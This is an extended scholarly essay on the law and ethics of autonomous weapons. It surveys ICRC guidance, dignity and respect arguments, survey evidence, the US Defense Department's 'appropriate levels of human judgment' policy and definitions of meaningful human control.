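Asaro notes that the ICRC calls these conditions guidance. They help a person interpret a situation, and applying them requires understanding motives, causes and local politics. This shows only that the task is difficult, but Asaro also makes a stronger claim. He says the law gives combatants a duty to deliberate about the lives their actions may take, rather than a calculation to perform, and that a machine cannot discharge this duty for them.

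Asaro compares this to a trial. A program might predict verdicts more accurately than judges reach them, but a defendant who got only the prediction would not have had a hearing, because a hearing includes the chance to argue that the rule should not apply. Armies delegate the authority to kill from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and at each level the person who receives it can answer for its use. Asaro concludes that a human must make an informed decision in every use of lethal force, and needs time, training and information to do so. He writes that someone who presses a button as a list of targets scrolls past may be "no better than an automaton".

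The treaty text partly supports Asaro, since it places important duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people plan in this sense. This shows that a person must make the assessment, but not that they must make it afresh for each strike. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each soldier in it, and the law allows them to fire. The comparison with a trial also has a weakness, because an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing and can lawfully be killed while asleep. Finally, the drafters of 1949 and 1977 may have assumed human combatants simply because there were no others, in which case their assumption is not a rule. Asaro wants a new treaty to state the duty explicitly, which would be the surest way to answer this last objection.

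A narrower version of his argument is harder to reject. It holds that someone has to determine that an attack is lawful, and that a machine's output isn't that determination, just as a blood test isn't a doctor's decision to operate.

### What the ICRC wants people to assess

The ICRC makes this narrower argument in a position paper that it first published in October 2025 and reissued that December. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks in an attack, but says people must decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

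To meet the second of these duties, a commander has to understand what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect the weapon. Using a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC concludes that weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, so that they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee, are likely to be unlawful in any setting. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by arguing from responsibility rather than law.

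To apply the principle of distinction, people have to assess status and intention, often from slight evidence. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps their legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts, though the two thefts would look the same on camera. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it only as a wish to negotiate. A commander who sent a swarm of weapons that could not recognize wounded or surrendering soldiers might even be denying quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors.

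Several states say that commanders assessing proportionality may judge military advantage across an attack as a whole, so a minor target can count for more as part of a larger plan. The ICRC accepts this where loitering munitions strike radars as part of one assault on an air-defense system. If the strikes are unconnected, each must be justified by its own advantage. In the two-hour patrol described earlier, the commander could count the radar's place in the enemy's network if an assault on that network was under way. If the munition was just looking for radars, the advantage of destroying that one radar would have to justify the risk to anyone nearby.

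To take precautions, commanders have to gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Neither instructions issued beforehand nor a device that switches the weapon off is enough by itself.

This, together with the duty to assess every possible strike in advance, is a demanding reading of the law, probably stricter than the one armies apply to artillery. The rules on proportionality and precautions refer only to what an attacker expects and what is feasible. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and this disagreement is one reason it wants a treaty.

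### Humanity and public conscience

The position paper sets aside one legal argument, which rests on the Martens clause. In 1899, delegates at The Hague could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a compromise clause, which later treaties repeat in updated form. Under this clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate both humanity and public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them.

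Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens clause can do. Schmitt regards it as a fallback where the law has gaps, and sees few gaps now that so many treaties govern attacks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause was not enough to outlaw nuclear weapons entirely, it is unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons by itself. It could still help lawyers interpret an unclear rule, or give states a reason to write a new one.

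It is also unclear how to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion surveys are the obvious evidence, and Jungherr and colleagues conducted one of the most useful. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to running a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

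Agreement with that principle was very strong, averaging 6.13 in the United Kingdom, 6.05 in the United States and 5.49 in China. The autonomous defense system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. It averaged 4.31 in the United States and 4.98 in China. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle tended to rate the system lower, but respondents' general opinion of AI's benefits predicted their ratings about four times as strongly.

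These averages may make the public look more accepting than it is. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China, and people who objected on principle were more likely to be missing from the ratings. The question also described a defensive system that attacks enemy units. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have divided people more sharply over principle.

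Even so, Human Rights Watch cannot cite the first answer as evidence of the public conscience and ignore the second. Many respondents seem to have endorsed a rule and then approved, at least mildly, of something that appears to break it. Some may not have seen a conflict. If an officer switches the system on, chooses where it operates and can switch it off, a respondent could reasonably think that it attacks without human intervention but is still under human control.

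## The argument that machine killing is wrong even when accurate, 2012 to 2026

Suppose testers obtained the missing error rates and found that one autonomous weapon attacked only enemy combatants, recognized every surrender and harmed fewer civilians than any human crew or other alternative. Many people would still not want it to kill anyone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use roughly this case in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020) to identify the principled objections, which they call deontological.

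One objection to this argument is that armies already kill impersonally. A mortar crew fires at a position, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots flying at 15,000 feet bombed people they never saw. Anyone who accepts these methods but rejects an accurate machine has to explain why the machine is worse.

### Dignity and the mortar shell

Asaro argued in 2012, mainly on legal grounds, that combatants have a duty to deliberate before they kill. Christof Heyns based his argument on dignity. In his 2013 report to the United Nations, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. In later papers he argued that a victim can plead with a human attacker, or at least hope for mercy, whereas a weapon's software only checks whether readings match a target profile.

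Some writers base the argument on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) examines this version and cites Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who think that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human means abandoning the concept of dignity. In another ICRC blog post, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), the writer calls this a moral line and complains that the person who authorizes such an attack never has to confront the killing.

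Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that asserting that the weapons threaten dignity begs the question. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) looks for an argument to support the assertion and finds none that works. He accepts that Kant's principle matters in war, but mostly for civilians. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender uses their deaths as a means. Bombing a munitions factory, while foreseeing that some people nearby will die, does not use their deaths this way, because the raid would succeed just as well if they were away.

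Soldiers have much less protection, since the enemy is allowed to kill them on purpose. If a programmer sets a weapon to attack enemy soldiers and it kills one of three standing in a field, Leveringhaus doubts that this soldier has a special complaint. With a mortar shell, chance would have decided which of the three died, and either way he died because he was a soldier in the wrong place. Critics can answer that the mortar crew at least know what it is to have a life to lose. Leveringhaus replies that the Kosovo pilots flew to a set of coordinates, released their bombs and went home, and that it is hard to imagine they had the value of human life foremost in mind.

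That reply is a little hasty, because a pilot could have thought about the people below and a machine couldn't. But this difference doesn't help the people who are killed. If respect requires attention to the particular person who dies, people killed by mortar fire aren't respected either. A mine is worse, since it reacts only to weight, while an accurate autonomous weapon at least checks that its target is a soldier. So anyone who relies on this idea of dignity must also condemn much ordinary warfare, and Leveringhaus notes that this leads toward pacifism.

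Other philosophers have similar doubts. Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that critics were stretching the concept of dignity, and saw no reason why victims should find an autonomous weapon more degrading than a crewed bomber. Amanda Sharkey (2018) was more sympathetic. She concluded that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, so campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could be an improvement. Through much of history, imprecise weapons left wounded soldiers to die slowly without medical care, and a weapon that killed at once might spare them that.

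Some scholars have tried to say more exactly what dignity requires. Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) proposes that a weapon shows basic respect if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. This standard is easy to apply, but it makes dignity depend on how the weapon performs, and Heyns's objection was not about performance. Haiden's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) recasts the problem as violence by things that have no experience against beings that do. This explains more clearly what the machine lacks, although a mine also lacks experience.

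The argument from dignity is more convincing outside war. Police may generally shoot to kill only when the particular person in front of them threatens someone's life, so the law already requires the individual attention that Heyns wanted. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) discusses dignity under human rights law, where it probably fits better than in the law of combat.

### Respect as a convention

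Sparrow made a different argument in *Robots and respect* (2016), starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 claim that even in war, anything we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as subjects. Soldiers can relate to each other in this way even when they kill each other, because they recognize each other as combatants. Sparrow first suggested that this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon picks the target, because nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die.

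Sparrow then raises a serious problem for his own suggestion. Unless the weapon is a moral agent, it is more naturally seen as a tool with which an officer kills people. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away. With a mine, nobody could know, because the victim isn't determined until someone steps on it. If officers who use missiles and mines can stand in the right relationship to the people they kill, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't. Sparrow adds that we might reasonably think less of missiles and mines because of this comparison.

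Sparrow eventually argues that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead holds despite those differences. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and infers that most people already think sending one treats the enemy like vermin. If so, an officer who sends one expresses disrespect, whatever the officer privately feels. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether it comes from a helicopter or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow answers that the officer is launching the aircraft, so we should judge the aircraft as the weapon.

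Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow, in a paper also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is "illusory". Nagel also condemned harming civilians as a way to attack an army, so a weapon that was better than soldiers at sparing civilians could be more respectful by his standard. In a later paper with Skerker, they added that the weapons most people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an accurate autonomous weapon need not do.

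In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which needn't be indiscriminate because an army can lay them around a base in a marked and fenced field. Anyone who still thinks them evil in themselves must have another reason. Sparrow's is that some weapons fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they kill.

But a convention depends on people accepting it, and the nine-country survey described earlier makes Sparrow's evidence look weaker, because respondents in most countries mildly approved of an autonomous defense system. They might still object to a robot that hunts individual soldiers, but if attitudes soften as the weapons become familiar, his objection will weaken too. Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but he still thinks it is enough for a treaty, which could fix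 the convention in place before it changes, as happened with chemical weapons.

Sparrow's final argument requires armies to avoid means of killing that people generally regard as degrading. It doesn't require anyone to pay attention to the victim, or to have a particular motive when the weapon fires.

### Judgment that rules can't capture

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. One of them goes like this:

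1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the second premise. McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose the rule is to spare any soldier who drops a rifle. A soldier drops one to pick up a grenade, so the programmers add an exception. Then another soldier picks up a grenade to throw it away from some children. On McDowell's view, the programmers will never finish adding exceptions. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. If either of them is right, software like Arkin's ethical governor will always fail to cover some cases.

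The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), attacked the first premise, arguing that programmers don't have to write the rules because a machine can work out patterns from large numbers of examples. This reply was fairly speculative in 2015 but is very strong now. A language model can usually tell a cruel joke from a kind one, though nobody wrote down rules for doing so, and the first premise is therefore false as a claim about how engineers must build machines.

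Purves and colleagues could still say that such a model imitates judgment without exercising it. They doubt that a machine could have any of several things real judgment might need, including consciousness and practical wisdom. But their argument would then no longer rest on the impossibility of writing complete rules. They say their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher thinks it unwise to say what AI can never do, since such claims tend to be disproven, and what has happened since supports his view.

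Even if machines can't make moral judgments, this may not matter much. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. Taking a camera for a gun is an empirical mistake, firing a moment too late is a practical one, and knowing all the facts but weighing them wrongly is a moral one. Machines may make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no judgment that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, preferring the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful ones. Purves and colleagues concede that this argument has some force, and rely instead on their other objection.

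### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection is that a person who kills in war must do so for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues ask us to imagine an indifferent soldier, who obeys every rule of war and takes no pleasure in harming people, but never treats the harm as a reason against an act. They also imagine a racist who attacks only legitimate targets, but who joined a just war because it lets him kill members of an ethnic group he hates. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man if someone else could go, even though the enemy would be no worse off. They argue that an autonomous weapon is like the indifferent soldier because it doesn't act on moral reasons either.

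Armies recruit some sociopaths by accident, but Purves and colleagues think this is very different from a policy of sending them to war in large numbers. In their view, a state that equips its forces with autonomous weapons has adopted something like that policy.

The requirement has a long history in just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. The theory requires right intention, and Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the soldier's state of mind. But a machine without reasons can't have bad ones, as two of the three philosophers later accepted in their paper with Skerker. If most soldiers kill out of hatred, replacing them with machines would be an improvement.

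Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, bases a reply on this point. Young argues that ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, whereas an autonomous weapon is certain not to act for the wrong ones. Young therefore prefers the weapon to ordinary troops. On motive alone, only ideal troops would be preferable to the weapon, and even then the lives it saved might matter more.

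Young is right that we should compare machines with the soldiers we have, but the conclusion depends on how bad a wrong motive is. Suppose 90 soldiers in 100 act for good reasons and 10 act from hatred. If a bad motive counts against a killing as much as a good one counts in its favor, the soldiers come out well ahead of 100 machines with no motives. The machines would come out ahead only if hatred counted more than nine times as heavily as a good motive. Someone could hold that it does, but they would have to argue for it separately.

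The right-reasons objection requires a motive at the moment of killing, which is awkward to write into law. Courts can sometimes establish what soldiers knew, but it is much harder to find out whether they fired from duty, fear or habit. Purves and colleagues call their objection a strong reason against using the weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

They also worry that their argument proves too much, since driverless cars don't act for moral reasons either, and most people welcome them. They answer that the absence of moral reasons matters when a machine decides who lives and who dies. A weapon exists to do this, while a car may have to do it only on the rare occasions when it can't avoid hitting someone. Cars would also save lives through quicker reactions and better attention, which have nothing to do with moral judgment. The distinction is sensible,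 but it makes cars and weapons differ only in degree, so the same reasoning would support using a weapon that saved enough lives.

Purves and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has an odd consequence for land mines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would have a moral defect that an ordinary mine lacks, because only the discriminating mine selects its victims, and it does so without the right reasons. They say it would still be much better than an ordinary mine, because it wouldn't kill children.

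If the problem is that machines have no moral reasons, engineers might try to build one that has them. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, see difficulties whether or not such a machine is conscious. If it isn't conscious, it will probably lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions. If it is conscious, it may have moral standing, and its makers will have created someone to do their bidding.

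### Can the commander supply the reasons?

The usual reply is that the reasons that matter are those of the person who decided to launch the weapon. The ICRC blog contributor who described software as a means of human control argued that launching an attack is still a human decision, even if the operator decides only something broad and "policy-like" and leaves individual targets to the software. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. In his view, they make no genuine decisions because they only carry out conditional orders that people wrote beforehand.

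This works well for simple weapons. The two soldiers died because the commander of the two-hour patrol wanted to destroy enemy radars so that aircraft could fly safely. The commander had no reason to kill those two in particular, but neither does an officer who orders an artillery barrage, so if a general reason is good enough for the barrage, it is also good enough for the munition.

The argument that a weapon only carries out its commander's intentions is weaker when the weapon does more of the moral weighing. Suppose a munition finds two radars, and a family is sheltering near one of them. The software estimates the harm, weighs it against the value of the target and attacks. The commander's wish to destroy radars only partly explains the attack, because it doesn't explain why the family's presence wasn't reason enough to hold back. A limit on civilian deaths set by the commander would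 at least be the commander's own, but if the software learned to weigh such cases from thousands of examples, the commander may not know which considerations led it to attack. Sparrow noted in 2016 that the more supporters praise these weapons' ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to describe them as tools that merely carry out someone's intentions.

Young also considers whether a weapon's behavior might directly express its commanders' reasons, and concludes that this would give no reason to prefer soldiers. That seems correct, since the same would be true of soldiers' behavior. Anyone who still prefers soldiers must think that, with a soldier, something more happens, or could happen, between the order and the shot.

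### The chance to refrain

Leveringhaus argued in a 2016 book, and again in a 2022 chapter, that human agency lies in the ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers have often held their fire even under orders. An autonomous weapon might pick its victim unpredictably, but once it has picked someone it will attack. Launching it therefore removes the last opportunity to revise the decision to kill.

George Orwell described a chance to show mercy in an essay about the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to shoot at enemy soldiers when one ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because a man in that state no longer looked like an enemy. The man was a lawful target and had no right to be spared. A designer could program a weapon to spare half-dressed soldiers, but that would be mercy toward a category, and it wouldn't help a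 soldier who looked pitiful in a way the designer hadn't foreseen.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on dignity or rights. Leveringhaus says that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and that pity, empathy and mercy are sometimes good motives for not killing. The argument also explains why mortar fire and autonomous weapons can feel different. A mortar crew can still hold fire seconds before a shell would land, whereas nobody could have spared the radar operators during the last hour and a half before they died.

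Leveringhaus accepts that the argument also applies, in varying degrees, to other weapons. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet still chooses whether to release the bomb, but can't see anyone who might inspire mercy. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon may have too little time to override it. On this argument, many weapons now in service are morally worse than people assume, and giving operators a radio link and a clear picture could make some autonomous weapons morally better. The argument requires that a person have a real chance to refrain, which means being able to see enough, and having enough time, to change their mind.

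People who are free to refrain from killing are also free to kill when they shouldn't. In 2012 Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without authorization and murdered civilians. An autonomous weapon would have done this only if someone had programmed it to attack them or it had malfunctioned badly. Refraining can also do harm. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell has argued that a human should decide at the point where a weapon is about to kill, because that is the last chance to reconsider. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh replies that reconsidering sometimes only makes a good outcome less likely. For example, an operator who panics and calls off the interception of a missile leaves the people in its path unprotected.

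Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could justify giving up the chance of mercy, because enemy soldiers have no right to it. He still insists that something is lost, so the weapons' defenders have to show that the humanitarian gains are large. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), Zając puts the burden on campaigners against the weapons, because they are asking governments to give up a technology that might transform war. He thinks they need a strong case and that their principled arguments rest on dubious premises. Neither says how many lives would settle the matter. But if a weapon saved hundreds of civilians for every soldier it replaced who would have spared an enemy, as Orwell did, it would be hard to refuse because of the lost chance of mercy.

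### A permission that soldiers can't give a machine

Skerker and colleagues approach the question from the victim's permission. They ask why soldiers may kill each other at all, and start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and the same liability to attack. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a duty to support just institutions, including other countries' armies when these protect their own populations.
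2. By enlisting, soldiers therefore give up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gain the matching permission to target them.
3. Only someone capable of having duties can hold such a permission. They must be able to understand moral rules as moral rules, which requires appreciating the value of a human life.
4. A machine can't do this, because it has no life of its own to value or lose.
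5. So soldiers can't give a machine permission to target them, and an officer who has their permission can't pass it on to one.

The last step of the argument is an analogy with a client who lets an accountant see her financial records but has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm. Similarly, the argument goes, an officer who delegates targeting to a machine breaks the arrangement between the two armies, and a wounded soldier can resent that officer in a way he couldn't rationally resent an enemy who shot him. On this view, everyone the machine targets is an illegitimate target, however closely it follows the rules.

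This is the most ambitious of the objections, and it requires that a being with duties do the targeting. It avoids several problems that the others have, because that being needs only the capacity for good motives and doesn't have to know the particular victim. A submarine officer who launches a missile at a distant city meets the requirement, since he has made the targeting decision himself and can grapple with what it means.

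Skerker and colleagues also answer Robillard's claim that the weapon's designers made the real decisions. They argue that soldiers exchange permissions with the people who use weapons against them. If soldiers exchanged permissions with designers, they would be entitled to kill an elderly engineer for having worked on an aircraft 30 years earlier.

But the objection, like Sparrow's argument from responsibility, covers only machines that are more than tools and less than moral agents. A referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. A simple weapon doesn't target anyone, so the officer who launches it does the killing, as with a rifle. A weapon sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war must be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could give it permission. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons, so their objection would probably not cover a munition that homes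 in on radar signals. They reply that a sophisticated weapon might follow the rules well because it makes few empirical and practical mistakes, without appreciating why the rules matter, so it need not be a moral agent.

The permission is also hypothetical. Nobody asks recruits which rights they give up, so Skerker and colleagues say that we can "model" them as giving up some and keeping others. But if soldiers had to choose the rules of a future war before knowing which side they would be on, many might well choose machines that wrongly killed 1 in 200 of those who tried to surrender over human troops who wrongly killed 1 in 50. Skerker and colleagues would answer that soldiers cannot give machines this permission, however much they want to. The soldiers could instead permit enemy officers to use such machines, much as a patient permits a surgeon to use an automated instrument, and it is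 not obvious why that permission would be impossible.

Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that their account is controversial, because many philosophers of war reject the moral equality of combatants and hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not permitted to kill anyone. The paper aims mainly to explain why so many people recoil from the idea of being killed by a robot, not to prove that the weapons are always wrong. One of the three admits to finding such a death no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

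### What happens to the people who kill

Some recent work is concerned less with the individual death than with what many such deaths do to the army that inflicts them. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue against the idea that systematic killing is desirable in war, and point out that it has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops the point using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in atrocities. In his account, killing becomes routine, so people have no occasion to ask whether it is right, and they stop seeing the victims as human. The 2026 paper argues that autonomous weapons make such systematic killing inevitable unless states ban them completely, and that people lose their moral skills as machines take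 over the work.

This argument treats the absence of anger and fear that supporters like in machines as a danger, because calm people following a procedure have often committed the worst crimes. It is only partly an objection of principle, since it depends on a forecast that using autonomous weapons will make officers careless about human life. An army might use them against ships and missiles for decades without that happening.

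Kelman's own examples also show that human presence does not guarantee restraint. He was writing about massacres such as the one at My Lai in 1968, where American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at close range. The soldiers could see their victims, and any of them could have refused to fire. Some did refuse, and a helicopter crew landed to protect the villagers. These choices saved lives, but most of the killing went ahead under orders. If routine dulls judgment, it can affect an officer who approves a long list of targets as well as one who launches a machine.

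## Two official phrases and the attempts to define them, 2012 to 2026

The soldiers who carried out the My Lai massacre could all have refused to fire, so requiring a person to take part in a killing isn't enough. A useful rule has to describe what that person must know and do. The US Department of Defense made an early attempt at such a rule on November 21, 2012, when it called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch had asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. The following April, Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" instead. Neither organization said exactly what it meant by "appropriate" or "meaningful", and scholars have been offering definitions ever since.

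### What the Pentagon requires

The American phrase formally applies to the design of weapons. The policy that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 requires engineers to design weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A separate clause requires the people who authorize or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The glossary in the 2023 version defines ordinary words such as "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

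The omission was deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, American officials explained that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. They added that judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use force, and does not require manual control. This is reasonable up to a point, since a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like staff officers planning to bomb a bridge next week. But if the department decides case by case what is appropriate, it is hard to see how an outsider could prove that it had set the level too low.

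The requirements that accompany the phrase are more definite. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. The munition on the two-hour patrol could meet all of these requirements without anyone seeing the radar. The department uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. It would probably not apply the term to this strike, because the commander meant to hit radars and the munition hit one.

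Many people think the policy is stricter than it is. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, complained in 2025 that Pentagon officials and world leaders often say the United States requires a human in the loop, when it does not.

### Revisions in 2023 and 2026

An official quoted by the Department of Defense described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change". The policy now mentions the area of an attack as well as its duration. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, while the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" this. The department also added its principles for artificial intelligence, which require staff to understand how a system works and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. It did not change the main phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a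 missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the department had again failed to explain its wording.

The 2012 policy also let the deputy secretary of defense waive most of the checks that senior officials had to make on a new autonomous weapon if there was an urgent military need. The deputy secretary could waive the check that the weapon's design allowed appropriate levels of judgment, but not the legal review. The department evidently treated judgment as separate from legality and less essential.

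On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should cover the software that chooses targets and assigns them to drones, as well as the drones themselves. The 2023 version applies only to weapons. If software found a radar and sent an ordinary missile at it, the requirement of human judgment might apply only if lawyers counted the software as part of the weapon.

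Senators have themselves tried to specify what the phrase requires. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails. Controllers would need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

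The radar munition would probably fail this test unless it had a radio link. But nearly everything on the committee's list is a means of control or a way to investigate afterwards. An operator could have a working abort switch and a complete data log and still not know whether the radar was a lawful target.

### What Anthropic's refusal exposed

In February 2026 the Pentagon's wording became part of a dispute with its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the company was blacklisted as a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

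Anthropic's phrase was "fully autonomous weapons", but the directive has no such category. It defines autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said nobody knows what people mean by Anthropic's term. He still thought the company's position was reasonable, because language models are not suited to running such weapons. He also said the Pentagon had not been planning to use them that way.

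Whether the radar munition counts as "fully autonomous" depends on the definition. If the term means that nobody can intervene after launch, the munition is fully autonomous only if it has no radio link. If it means that the machine sets its own goals, the munition isn't fully autonomous even without a link. The directive would permit all these versions once senior officials had approved them, so a supplier who wanted a person to approve every strike could not rely on it to require that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the department can deal with the confusion by updating its definitions rather than starting again.

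### Meaningful human control, and the person watching a light bulb

Article 36 takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. It introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. As Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, report, the group set three requirements:

1. **Information.** The operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why anyone or anything has proposed a specific object as a target.
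2. **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
3. **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The word "meaningful" is there mainly to exclude nominal human control, such as a person firing a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything about the target. Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", was otherwise flexible about wording. In a 2014 briefing it listed "appropriate" among the possible substitutes for "meaningful", and "human judgement" among those for "human control". It was therefore willing to treat a phrase very like the rival one as equivalent to its own.

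Article 36 was stricter about the size of an attack. It wanted people to control each individual attack, though it accepted that one attack could include several targets. If the two-hour patrol is a single attack, the commander started it and can be held accountable for it. But nobody knew about this particular radar, so the strike probably fails the requirement for "adequate" information, although a commander could reply that information about a type of target is enough over an empty desert.

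The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro helped to found, went further in 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, the ability to react to any change since they planned the attack, time to deliberate about the target, and a quick way to abort. The radar strike meets almost none of these conditions.

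Horowitz and Scharre object that most of the history of warfare would also fail this definition. Soldiers have lacked perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. They are right that a definition that rules out thrown rocks misses what is new about autonomous weapons. But a rock lands within seconds, so the facts rarely change while it is in the air. In the commander's case, the facts had ninety minutes to change, so the inability to abort matters much more.

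### A definition drawn from existing practice

Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. He and Horowitz wanted a definition that would not rule out weapons in use without controversy, so they looked at how people already control them. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that people supervise but that can fire at incoming rockets and missiles without approval for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre thought all these people had meaningful control, and proposed three components:

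1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers design and test the weapon, and instructors train its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

The commander of the patrol chose to launch the munition, knew how it worked and had checked the area. If that area is empty desert and the munition has passed its tests, the strike is permissible. Horowitz and Scharre do not require an abort switch. They would also let people rely on each other's work. One officer could check the area and another launch the munition, provided each answers for their own part.

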